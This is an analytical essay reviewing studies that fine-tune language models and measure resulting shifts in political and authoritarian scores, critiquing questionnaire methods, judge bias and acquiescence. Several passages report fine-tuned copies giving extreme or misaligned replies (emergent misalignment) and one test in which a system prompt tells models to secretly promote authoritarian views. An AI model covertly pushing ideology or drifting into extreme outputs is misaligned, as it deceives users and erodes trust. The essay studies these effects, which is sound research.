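Several researchers have trained a model on new text and then found that it scored as more authoritarian, or more partisan, on a political questionnaire. Each study's design rules out some other explanations for the change in score but not all of them, so similar results can support quite different conclusions.

A more authoritarian or partisan result after fine-tuning shows at least that the model's score changed. The cause may be a new answering habit, such as agreeing more often. The model may also have learned to answer as a certain kind of person would, perhaps only when the prompt resembles its training text. The strongest claim, that its stance has changed in general, requires the model to take the new side in ordinary tasks too, when nothing in the prompt leads it to answer as that kind of person.

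### An essay on evolution, rewritten as tweets

A summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, ran the experiment most directly relevant to authoritarianism. The fellow took 848 excerpts from a public-domain essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The fellow then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1, one on the original excerpts, one on the rewritten excerpts and one on an even mix of the two. The three copies and the starting model each took the PCT ten times.

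The copy trained on the tweets scored significantly more authoritarian. The copy trained on the mix also scored more authoritarian, but by a smaller margin. The fellow published some of the models' written explanations of their answers, and these also showed a political shift.

Few studies of this kind have such a close control. The original and rewritten excerpts cover the same subject, so neither the topic of evolution nor fine-tuning itself can explain why one copy of the model became more authoritarian than the other. The datasets within each of Kamal and colleagues' pairs were much less alike.

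The tweets differ from the control text in two ways besides imitating Trump. First, a language model wrote the tweets, while Wallace, a Victorian naturalist, wrote the control text. One reader of the results asked how the experiment differed from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text shows no visible sign of it. Trump's style is plainly visible in the tweets, so it is the simpler explanation, but repeating the experiment with models that don't pass traits to each other this way, as the reader suggested, would settle the question. Second, the tweets are short and emphatic, and Wallace's prose is neither. GPT-4o mini could rewrite the Wallace excerpts in the style of an excited football commentator, and a copy trained on those would control for both differences.

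The fellow checked whether the rewriting had brought in any politics. GPT-4o mini labelled each tweet on a scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. It rated nearly all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. This makes it unlikely that the copy simply learned right-wing opinions from its training text. But GPT-4o mini had also written the tweets, and its labels measure left and right, while the finding is about authority. A tweet that praises the strong species and mocks the weak ones could count as neutral on taxes and immigration and still teach a model something about dominance.

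More forceful answers alone would probably have lowered the social score, not raised it. GPT-4.1 was in the libertarian-left quadrant in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, and a model that keeps its opinions but changes "disagree" to "strongly disagree" moves further from the centre. A habit of agreeing, or of picking the last option, is harder to rule out. Either could raise the social score, and the main write-up doesn't mention testing opposites of the propositions or reversing the list of options. It also describes ten repeats but no rewordings, so the confidence intervals cover only sampling noise.

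The written explanations fit an adopted character better than a habit of picking the last option. If a model picked that option for its place in the list, there would be no particular reason to expect a matching political argument. The explanations are not conclusive, since a model can generate a justification for whatever answer it has already given.

The smaller effect in the mixed copy also fits, and the ten runs could show how the mixing works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy trained on Wallace averages −4 on the social axis, the copy trained on tweets averages +1, and the mixed copy averages −2. The mixed copy might have a milder version of the same attitudes, with all ten scores near −2. Or it might take on the character in some runs but not others, since six scores near −4 and four near +1 also average −2. (If each proposition was sent separately, the switching would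 happen within a run, and one would have to compare the ten answers to each proposition instead.) The average describes the model reasonably well only in the first case, because in the second no run scores near −2.

Separate evidence suggests that writing style can convey political views. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* cites research that found more noun-based constructions in conservative language, and other research that inferred people's ideology from their non-political posts. A model trained on much of the internet has presumably learned such associations. Another reader pointed out that earlier experiments had already made models act like a particular person by training them on that person's tastes in art or food. On that view, the tweets strongly indicate whom the model is supposed to speak as.

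Training on taste can also have broader effects. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained on statements of unpopular preferences in music, architecture and similar areas. It then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, on average, to questions that researchers use to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The comparison was a matching dataset of popular preferences. The two datasets are closer in form than Wallace's original prose and the tweets, because both consist of statements of taste.

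If the model has adopted a character, that character may also appear outside the domain of its training text. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a trained persona appears in that domain and in others. When training updated the whole model, the two rates often followed a straight line after each was converted to a position on a bell curve. Sycophancy appeared in new domains at about the same rate as in the trained one. Nobody has tested this relationship for Trump's style. A natural next step would be to count how often each copy uses the style when asked for a recipe, and check whether that count predicts its shift on the PCT.

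The fellow also suggests that the result may help explain why chat models lean left. Developers train their models on people's ratings of replies, the raters favour a certain style, and the model may associate that style with left-wing views. A reader objected that developers don't train for style alone and have deliberately steered their models away from statements that sound right-wing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that one very distinctive style can move the score, but it doesn't test the polite, tidy style of an ordinary chat assistant.

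The data support the conclusion that the style of the text changed the score. The most plausible explanation is that the model adopted a character, though a habit of agreeing may account for part of the change. The data don't show a general change of stance, since all the political evidence comes from the questionnaire answers and their accompanying explanations.

### Favourite sports teams and number-only answers

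Terry shows the risk of testing only one copy, because the copies trained on Southern and coastal sports teams changed in mostly the same way. The details of the measurement suggest why their answers changed at all.

The Southern copy was trained on only 99 examples and the coastal copy on 98, with four passes through each set. The reply in each example was just a team's name. Terry had fixed the nine political questions in advance and asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and "only a number" in reply to each. Terry limited the reply to a single token, took the five most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one.

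On eight of the nine questions, the starting model gave over 95% of its probability to a single digit. The trained copies spread theirs much more widely. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the starting model had answered 9 with near certainty, and both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the starting model gave 5. So each copy gave some answers that look extremely conservative and others that look extremely liberal.

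Some of this could be noise. Suppose a copy keeps its old answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks a digit at random. The random digits average 4.5, so a rating of 9 falls to

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.1

while a rating of 5 barely moves, to 4.9. An answer at the end of the scale can only move inwards, and a reader might take that for a loss of support for gay marriage. But random digits would produce a 0 on ICE only 2% of the time, which is hard to call "often", and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. Noise alone is therefore not enough.

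The training format may partly explain these results. Every example contained the same question, and nearly every one had a different reply. A model can only fit such data by spreading its probability over many short answers, and it may have done the same on other questions that require a short answer. Terry suggested that the copies had learned to express opinions at all, which would help explain why the new ratings were often so blunt.

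Asking for reasons was more informative than looking at the ratings. Terry picked ratings that differed sharply from the starting model's, placed each one in the conversation as if the copy had just given it, and asked why it had chosen that number. The copy gave 50 replies for each rating, and the starting model sorted them into real justifications, evasions, contradictions, reversals, and incoherent text.

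The Southern copy gave conflicting replies about its rating of 1 for gay marriage. One reply was that it did not support gay marriage. Another retracted the rating: "My response should have been a 9." A third described marriage equality as a basic human right without addressing the conflict with the rating. The coastal copy's replies were less coherent overall. Its explanation for rating abortion a 9 was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Even excluding incoherent replies, the coastal copy justified its ratings less often than the Southern copy did.

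A reversal doesn't prove that the rating was an accident. Terry chose which ratings the copies had to justify, including some that a copy would rarely have given by itself, so it isn't surprising that the copies sometimes reversed them. The starting model was never asked to justify a 1 for gay marriage, and it might have reversed that rating too.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Terry asked all three models to explain three ratings that were normal for the starting model, such as a 9 for gay marriage. The starting model nearly always gave a straightforward justification, usually after saying that an AI has no personal opinions. The trained copies also avoided answering, contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense about these ratings. If they had acquired new political views, they should have had trouble only with the ratings that no longer fitted those views. Their trouble with both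 kinds suggests that the training damaged their ability to explain any rating.

Both the models' scores and the way they answered changed. The evidence for a regional character is weak because the two copies were so similar. The evidence for a changed stance is even weaker, because the same copy could defend a rating, retract it and contradict it.

### Training on partisan answers

Style and sports are only loosely connected to politics, but other researchers have deliberately tried to make models partisan and have usually succeeded by their own measures. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models, such as RoBERTa, on politically slanted plain text and used the PCT to measure their political positions. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used the same measure in *PoliTune*, but found that training on plain text was an inefficient way to shift a larger model. Its position shifted much more reliably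 when similar material was written as instructions and replies.

The right-leaning data came from posts on Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning data came from posts in Democratic groups on Reddit. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model filtered the posts and wrote a matching instruction for each, producing 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. Llama 3 also wrote smaller sets of paired replies, one with the desired slant and one against it, and the researchers trained the models to prefer the first. In one right-leaning pair, about checking sources on geopolitical history, the preferred reply recommends the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one recommends the *New York Times* and the BBC.

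The researchers trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) and tested them at intervals during training. The models took the PCT and also gave free-text opinions, which GPT-4 scored from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Both measures moved in the direction of the training data. For Llama 3, this happened with both right-leaning and left-leaning text, so the shifts can't be explained by an effect that is the same whatever the text says. For example, if a model that started on the left began guessing, its answers would drift towards the centre, which might exaggerate a move to the right but couldn't push the model further left.

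The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. The free-text prompts were requests for the model's ideology and its opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, which are close to what the model learned directly from the training data. Two of the five prompts are identical, so there were only four different questions. No copy of the model was trained on neutral instructions, so the size of the purely political effect is uncertain.

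Some of the published replies also show that an answer's score can differ from the politics of its text. One trained copy, whose other answers are plainly left-wing, strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. This is conventionally the right-wing priority, and a scoring rule would presumably count it as such, but the copy defended it by talking about people left behind by stagnant wages. An earlier version, trained without the paired replies, also strongly agreed. Its reason was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, which if anything supports the opposite answer. These copies had learned to sound partisan more thoroughly than they had learned which options partisans choose.

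A similar gap appeared when the researchers asked two Mistral copies about their ideology. The right-leaning copy gave a coherent list that included the free market, the traditional family and gun rights. The left-leaning copy called itself a libertarian, supported the rule of law, and stopped mid-thought. On public education, though, the two copies disagreed in the way one would expect.

*PoliTune* therefore supports the claims that the political content of the fine-tuning text caused the change and that at least Llama 3 showed a partisan character in both formats. The tests don't show whether these models would also slant a news summary or a letter to a landlord, because every test asked for an opinion.

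### Five positions, four questionnaires and 1,000 bills

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained models towards five positions in American politics (progressive-left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative-right). They compared the models' questionnaire results with the models' decisions on bills in Congress.

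To label the training text, Paschalides and colleagues first scored politicians from 0 (left) to 1 (right) with a method from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The method takes a table of how often each member co-sponsored each other member's bills and finds the few dimensions that best reproduce it. The first dimension mostly reflects how active a member is, and the second, which tends to match left-right position, serves as the ideology score. They grouped the scores into five clusters and collected statements by politicians in each. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and added a question for each.

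They trained Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion), first towards the left, right or centre and then, for the left and right, towards one of the two narrower positions. This gave 15 copies. Every prompt, in training and in testing, included the statement that the model had "a strong and unwavering political ideology". The prompt normally didn't name the ideology, so a copy could only get it from its training. For comparison, they gave the starting models the same tests with the ideology named in the prompt.

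Fine-tuning separated the broad positions on the PCT much better than naming the ideology in the prompt did. On the economic axis, the progressive-left models were 2.44 points to the left of the centrist ones when the prompt named the ideology, and 7.38 points after fine-tuning. On the social axis, the progressive-left models became more libertarian and both kinds of right-wing model became more authoritarian.

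The differences between neighbouring positions were small and not statistically significant. The conservative-right copies were 1.9 points to the right of the right-wing copies, and the progressive-left copies were 1.0 point to the left of the left-wing copies. This gives little support to the paper's claim that models can take on "nuanced" ideologies. The paper probably also overstates the significance of the broad differences. Paschalides and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻²⁵, but with only 15 copies, values that small almost certainly come from treating several results from the same copy as independent.

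The other three questionnaires were Political Coordinates, with 30 questions, and the Nolan test and the World's Smallest Political Quiz, with ten each. On the two ten-question tests, the starting models' results barely changed with the ideology named in the prompt, while the tuned copies' results did change. This shows that the finding doesn't depend on the PCT's propositions or weights. But all four tests require opinions on political statements, as did much of the training.

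The bills are a more demanding test. Each copy read 1,000 bills and decided whether it would co-sponsor them, and Paschalides and colleagues then calculated its ideology score by the same method used for politicians. The table shows the average scores of the three models in each position. The appendix lists no average for conservative-right politicians.

| Position | Politicians | Starting models, ideology named | Fine-tuned copies, ideology not named |
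|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-left | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Left-wing | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Centre | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conservative-right | – | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The five fine-tuned copies are in the expected order, both on average and for each of the three models separately. Five copies voting at random would land in that order about once in 120 attempts, and here it happened for all three models. A habit of favoring certain positions or labels could not produce this order if all five copies shared it. This is the best evidence in these experiments that political fine-tuning affects more than questionnaire answers.

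However, fine-tuning widened the gap between the progressive left and the centre only on the PCT, where the gap was three times as large as when the prompt simply named the ideology. On the bills, the gap shrank from 0.29 with the prompt to 0.23 with fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the copies had trained on thousands of first-person opinions, which resemble PCT answers but not, for the most part, decisions about legislation. The PCT scores alone would overstate how much further fine-tuning pushed these models than a sentence in the prompt could.

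Paschalides and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fine-tuned copies voted more like real politicians. They count a model as a match if its score is within one standard deviation of the average for politicians in that position. Their table marks 13 of the 15 fine-tuned copies and eight of the 15 prompted starting models as matches. However, applying the rule strictly to the deviations in the same table gives seven matches for each group. The appendix lists politicians' averages for four of the positions, and these differ from the averages that the deviations imply. Measured against the appendix averages, 11 of the 12 prompted models match, but only six of the 12 fine-tuned copies do. None of these counts changes the order of the copies, but the last two contradict the claim that fine-tuning brought the votes closer to those of politicians.

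Each prompt also gave the sponsor's party, which made the votes easier to predict than a politician's would be from the text alone. A copy trained on Republican opinions could have reached a high score by supporting Republican bills whatever their content. That would still be partisan behaviour, but shallow, and hiding the party would show how much of the order remains. The models may also have tended to say yes. Most of them scored well above the average politician on the dimension that reflects a member's activity, which suggests that they agreed to co-sponsor unusually many bills. In principle, the ideology score separates this tendency from left and right, which is an advantage over the PCT.

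It is uncertain how far the change extends beyond these tests, because every training example and every test included the sentence about an unwavering ideology. That sentence may have become the cue for the trained character. One published reply suggests that the character could be superficial. Asked about the social acceptance of transgender people, a conservative-right copy of Phi-2 called it somewhat bad for society, but it also stressed individual freedoms, said that everyone deserves respect, and described the issue as complex, much as an ordinary chat assistant would. Running the bills and questionnaires again without the cue would take little effort and would show whether the model takes the stance by default or only when prompted to.

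The data support the claim that the models' left-right partisanship carries over from questionnaires to votes, at least while the cue is in place. The evidence about authority is weaker because the bills yield only a left-right score, so the votes can't corroborate the shift on the PCT's social axis. That shift may also reflect cultural conservatism more than attitudes to authority.

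## Free-text tests and authoritarianism scales

Besides votes on bills, researchers can use free text and questionnaires to check whether fine-tuning made a model more authoritarian or more extreme. They can have a judge score the model's free text for extreme content, or give the model questionnaires that psychologists designed to measure authoritarianism. The results depend heavily on how "authoritarian" and "extreme" are defined, and people often treat a high PCT social score as evidence of both.

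### What the social axis leaves out

Many psychologists study authoritarianism through *right-wing authoritarianism* (RWA), a three-part construct that Bob Altemeyer introduced in 1981. Authoritarian submission is a general willingness to accept what established authorities say and do. Authoritarian aggression is support for harming people when a proper authority approves of it. Conventionalism is a strong commitment to society's traditional norms. *AuAu* points out that RWA does not measure party-political conservatism, despite its name.

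The PCT's social axis touches on all three parts, but it mixes them with much else. Eleven of the 62 propositions are about religion or sex, and others are about marijuana and abstract art. If a model's answers to the six propositions on sex went from the most permissive to the strictest, its social score would rise by about 2.8 points (an average of 0.47 per proposition). That is more than any average social shift that Kamal and colleagues found in their four main models, yet the model might be no more willing to obey a government or punish dissent.

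Extremism can mean distance from the centre of the map. By that definition, a typical model that becomes more authoritarian becomes less extreme, because it starts on the libertarian left. For example, a move from (−5, −5) to (−5, −1) reduces its distance from the centre from 7.1 to 5.1 points. Extremism can also mean support for things like political violence, dictatorship or denying a group its rights, which is the meaning that worries people.

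The PCT barely covers the second meaning. Some of its propositions concern racial superiority, the advantages of a one-party state, and violence by the state, such as the death penalty and military action that defies international law, but none concerns whether citizens may use violence for political ends. A model that came to favour violent revolution might even score as more libertarian if it also agreed more strongly that all authority should be questioned.

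### Economics answers and extreme replies

Graham and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 for extremism in the second sense. They had trained each copy on only 50 to 200 examples. The right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics copies all learned from the same 200 questions, with answers in dry academic prose. They wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and another 85 to draw out hard-left ones, such as denial of communist atrocities. Each copy answered every prompt three times, and GPT-4.1 rated how extreme each reply was on a scale from 0 to 1.

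| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning economics in a chat assistant's tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The right-leaning copy's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on right-wing prompts, but this is not clear evidence of right-wing extremism, because the score rose just as much on left-wing prompts. The balanced copy, which serves as the control, also reached 0.28 on right-wing prompts, so the right-leaning answers made no difference there. On left-wing prompts, they added 0.09 relative to the control. Only the copy with the assistant's tone shows the one-sided pattern that a purely ideological change would produce.

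Much of the rise may therefore come from the model refusing less often. Many of the prompts invite extreme answers, for example by treating a bigoted claim as common ground or by asking the model to argue for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 70 of 100 such prompts and 30% of its 30 answers are extreme, which makes nine extreme answers. If training reduces the refusals to 10 and changes nothing else, 30% of 90 answers are extreme, which makes 27. The share of prompts that get an extreme answer has tripled, though the model's answers are no more extreme than before.

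Restraint can't have weakened in every respect, though. Graham and colleagues also wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. The right-leaning copy pushed back slightly more than the starting model (0.82 against 0.74, where 1 is full pushback), so it hadn't simply started agreeing with whatever a user believes. General damage is also an unlikely explanation, because the copy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by only half a percentage point.

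The best evidence for an ideological change comes from eight neutral questions, each asking what the model thinks about a group or topic, such as immigrants or women in leadership. Graham and colleagues collected 20 replies to each question, and the judge labelled every reply as extreme or not. The right-leaning copy gave extreme replies 28% of the time, while the starting model and the balanced copy never did. Training on academic economics can't explain that difference, because the balanced copy was trained on the same questions in the same register.

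The 28% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7% to 48%, because the rate varied from zero on two of the questions to 70% on the question about Jewish people. The tone of the training text also made a large difference, as the rate was only 2% with the assistant's tone. A copy trained on 62 practical business questions with right-leaning answers had a rate of 8%. The left-leaning copy's 1% doesn't mean that it was moderate, since questions about ethnic groups and gay marriage give little opportunity to express hard-left views. It had the highest score of the five models in the table on the left-wing prompts.

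These results also come from training on narrow data alone. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary assistant examples, the right-leaning copy's average lean on ten unrelated subjects almost returned to the starting model's, while the left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4.1 was both the starting model and the judge. If it rates replies that resemble its own more leniently, this bias would exaggerate every increase from the starting model to the copies. The bias should affect all the copies, however, so comparing the right-leaning and balanced copies with each other is safer than comparing either with the starting model.

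The yes-or-no labels matched the judge's 0-to-1 scores on 92% of replies, but both came from the same model, so they could share its biases. Graham and colleagues also read every reply the judge had flagged and largely agreed with its judgments. Reading only the flagged replies can catch false alarms but not extreme replies that the judge missed.

They later repeated the right-wing prompts with five replies each, on a scale where 1 meant safe. Converted back to extremity scores, the results were 0.14 for the starting model, 0.40 for the right-leaning copy and 0.29 for the balanced one. This time the right-leaning copy was clearly more extreme than its control. This gives more support to the claim of right-wing extremism, but the right-leaning copy's score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on the same 85 prompts, so it is hardly a fixed property of the model.

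*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in research on emergent misalignment. It cites Gupta and colleagues, who found that misalignment rates for identical replies varied considerably with the judge or cut-off score, and Dickson, who found that the rate depended on the format of the reply. The paper's benchmark uses two judges from different companies and compares each fine-tuned model with its starting model on the same prompts. For 12 of its 13 training datasets, the benchmark also has a control that pairs the same training prompts with harmless answers.

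Domingues and colleagues also report refusals separately, which would distinguish the two explanations in the invented example above. They score eight behaviours individually, including discrimination, deception and sycophancy, because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. The label "extreme" has the same problem as "misaligned", since a copy that disparages immigrants and one that excuses revolutionary terror could both score 0.3.

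### The same copies on multiple-choice tests

To do without a judge, Graham and colleagues used OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. They read the probabilities of the option letters and compared them with the answers of American Democrats and Republicans:

similarity to a group = 1 − average distance between the model's answers and the group's

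partisan score = similarity to Democrats − similarity to Republicans

The distance between two sets of answers is how far probability must move along the ordered options to turn one set into the other. Moving all the probability from one end to the other gives a distance of 1, so with four options, moving it all by one step gives a distance of one third.

The starting model had a partisan score of +0.05, the right-leaning copy +0.01 and the left-leaning copy +0.07. These changes look small beside the free-text results, partly because of how the score works. The score cannot exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, which is probably small on many subjects. The left-leaning and right-leaning copies were 0.24 apart on the 2020 questions about guns, but 0.01 apart on trust in science.

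The two similarities are more informative than the difference between them. The right-leaning copy's similarity to Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while its similarity to Democrats stayed at 0.71. Its similarity to the American public as a whole also rose. By this measure, it had lost a Democratic lean and become more like the average respondent. Yet the same copy gave extreme replies to more than a quarter of the open questions about groups and topics. A survey for the general public mostly offers answers that ordinary people give, so it can miss extreme views that a model would express in free text.

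Graham and colleagues' second test without a judge had 159 questions with two options, one typical of the right and one of the left. The right-leaning copy picked the left option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%. This is the expected order, and a preference for one answer letter shared by all three copies couldn't produce it. There is no figure for the starting model, so the test shows how the copies differ but not how far each moved from that model.

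The researchers repeated the free-text test of political lean and the two-option test on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Both columns use a scale from 0 (entirely right-wing) to 1 (entirely left-wing).

| Gemma 3 trained on | Lean of free text | Share of left options chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Balanced economics | 0.52 | 0.32 |
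| Left-leaning economics | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The starting model is left of the midpoint in free text but right of it in the two-option test, so the side it appears to be on depends on the format. In free text, the right-leaning copy moved by only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1, and the balanced copy moved slightly more than the right-leaning one. In the two-option test, the right-leaning copy moved more, by 0.18 compared with 0.07 for the balanced one.

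But the two-option test also put the copy trained on food advice 0.12 to the right, though its training text wasn't about politics and its free text hardly moved. Someone who had used only that test would have found a political shift two-thirds the size of the one from right-leaning economics. Pseudoscience may have some political associations, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it makes the larger shifts on the two-option test harder to interpret.

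Graham and colleagues suggest that the balanced copies moved right because even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with the starting model's answers. A simpler reading is that these copies learned to stay in the middle. On economics questions left out of the training, GPT-4.1 started left of the midpoint at 0.54, and the balanced copy scored 0.50, the midpoint. The copy could therefore have moved right without acquiring right-wing views.

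Answers to forced-choice questions can also reflect associations between words. Graham and colleagues asked their GPT-4.1 copies about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The copy trained on right-leaning academic answers chose "starboard" over "port" 58% of the time, up from 47% before training, and also chose "right" and "clockwise" more often. Its choices between east and west did not change. These choices are presumably not political opinions, but the copy produced them in the same way as its answers about taxes.

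### A benchmark for authoritarianism

*AuAu* measures authoritarianism directly, in four kinds of test that it applies to 17 models:

- The model rates its agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires, using listed options.
- It responds to the same statements in free text, and three LLM judges decide whether it agrees.
- It reads 120 short scenarios and picks one of five ways to act, in shuffled order.
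- It carries out 1,000 writing requests on political issues, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, and a judge checks whether the text endorses any of the three parts of RWA without enough criticism.

The first and third tests share the PCT's forced-choice weakness. The second and fourth avoid it but rely on judges. For the free-text responses, all three judges had to agree before a response counted as authoritarian, and in a check against human labels they caught only 38% of the authoritarian responses. They wrongly flagged 3% of the others. *AuAu* corrects for both kinds of error:

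true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judges flag 10% of a model's responses, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20%. The correction removes the average error but magnifies the uncertainty, because an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly three points in the estimate. Grok 4.1 Fast's estimate is 52%, with an interval from 34% to 100%.

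When models responded to the statements in free text, the estimated rates of authoritarian responses ranged from 15% to 79%. In the writing requests, no model exceeded 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable, since models have to react to a statement about law and order, but a request for a policy paper may not give them a reason to express an authoritarian view. Still, a high rate on the questionnaires doesn't mean that a model writes authoritarian text at a similar rate.

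A scale could still be useful if models with higher scores wrote more authoritarian text. *AuAu* checked this across 14 models:

| Test | Correlation with the writing requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, listed options | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Statements, free text | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The listed options predicted nothing, which weakens any claim based only on agree-or-disagree answers. But with only 14 models, the intervals are wide enough that a moderate relationship is still possible. Part of the advantage of free text may come from the judging, since a version of Gemma 4 helped judge both the free-text responses and the writing requests. If it wrongly rates a certain style as authoritarian, models that write in that style would score high on both.

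The content of the questionnaires may explain some of the failure. One of the 15 includes items about dressing carefully and checking that the stove is off, because its designer regarded rigid habits as part of an authoritarian personality. A person can answer these items from experience, but a language model can't, so its answers are probably weak evidence of how it would write a policy paper.

*AuAu* tests one model at several stages of training. It compares the base version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, with three versions from later stages of chat training. All three scored as more authoritarian than the base model on the statements with listed options. On the writing requests, their rates were lower than the base model's, which was already low. A fine-tuning study that used only the questionnaire would therefore have reported that chat training made Olmo more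 authoritarian, and missed the slight change in the other direction on the writing requests.

The tests can detect a large change. A system prompt telling the models to secretly promote authoritarian views raised agreement with authoritarian statements in 15 of the 17 models, and the same 15 also wrote far more authoritarian text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 showed neither change. So the poor correlation across ordinary models partly reflects how little they differ, and doesn't show that the scales are completely insensitive to authoritarianism.

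### How reversed statements expose acquiescence

Eleven of the 15 questionnaires include reversed statements, which an authoritarian should disagree with. One scale has both "Most people cannot be trusted" and "Most people can be trusted". Such pairs serve the same purpose as the political opposites Faulborn and colleagues added to the PCT's statements.

An imaginary model initially rejects every authoritarian statement and accepts every reversed one. Training then changes its answers to 20% of the items, in one of two ways.

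| After training | Agrees with authoritarian statements | Agrees with reversed statements | Authoritarian answers on a balanced scale | The same without reversed statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agrees with 20% of statements regardless of content | 20% | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Takes the authoritarian side on 20% of statements | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Without reversed statements, a habit of agreeing looks exactly like a change of view. A balanced scale only halves the false increase, because the model already agreed with the reversed statements and can't do so more often, so the total alone is still ambiguous. If the second column of percentages shows that agreement with the reversed statements hasn't fallen, the model probably hasn't changed its view. A researcher who wants to claim that fine-tuning made a model more authoritarian should report both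 columns.

Reversed statements also change what a scale's apparent reliability means. Psychologists call a scale internally consistent if people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. *AuAu* has two versions of a questionnaire about whether the world is a dangerous place. The version without reversed statements was consistent across models, and the revised version with them was not. Acquiescence would produce this result, which *AuAu* calls surprising. If some models tend to agree more than others do, whatever the statement, they will score higher on every item worded in the same direction, and the scale will look consistent. Acquiescence can't be the full explanation, because another scale with reversed statements was reasonably consistent.

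*AuAu* acknowledges that reversing statements has a limit, because rejecting an authoritarian statement and endorsing its reversal may not be the same attitude. Someone can deny both that obedience is the most important virtue for children and that it is unimportant. Position bias had only a small effect, as reversing the order of the answer options changed the average rate of authoritarian answers by about three percentage points and left the models' ranking nearly the same (a correlation of 0.93).

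### The F-scale, world leaders and role models

The F-scale is a questionnaire that Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in 1950 to measure susceptibility to fascism. Psychologists criticised it heavily and mostly replaced it with the RWA scale. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 of the F-scale's statements to eight models in English and Mandarin. For each statement, the models chose one of six levels of agreement and gave a reason. The score was the average rating, from 1 to 6.

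In English, all eight models scored below the midpoint of 3.5, ranging from 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to just under 3. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 2.7 to 3.9. Adding a neutral option made no significant difference for the three models tested on both versions.

This version seems to contain no reversed statements, whereas the one in *AuAu* has 22 statements in each direction, so a model that agreed more readily in Mandarin would score as more authoritarian in Mandarin. The next test gives some reason to suspect this happened. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of how the leader was handling the economy. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and compared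 leaders of democracies with leaders of autocracies.

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, but six also rated democratic leaders higher. Ministral 8B's average rose from −0.21 to +0.28 for authoritarian leaders and from −0.02 to +0.31 for democratic ones. Most of that is a general increase in approval. The gap between the two groups is a better measure because a tendency to approve raises both averages and cancels out, as it does when a questionnaire includes reversed statements. The gap shrank in six of the eight models, from 0.19 to 0.04 for Ministral, so political preference also changed somewhat.

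The third test has no list of options and doesn't mention politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the language models to name role models for 222 nationalities. Between a third and a half of the names were political figures. A judge model classified 36% of those figures as authoritarian in the English answers and 42% in the Mandarin answers. Two people reviewed 100 of these classifications and found most of them plausible.

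These shares may be high partly because "role model" is a vague phrase, which a model can take to mean someone important in a country's history. In a smaller trial in English with 20 countries, DeepSeek V3's authoritarian share was 33% when asked for role models, 69% when asked for "famous" people, and 19% when the prompt defined a role model as someone with positive social values. Some countries have also had few democratic leaders to name. For countries now under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political figures were authoritarian.

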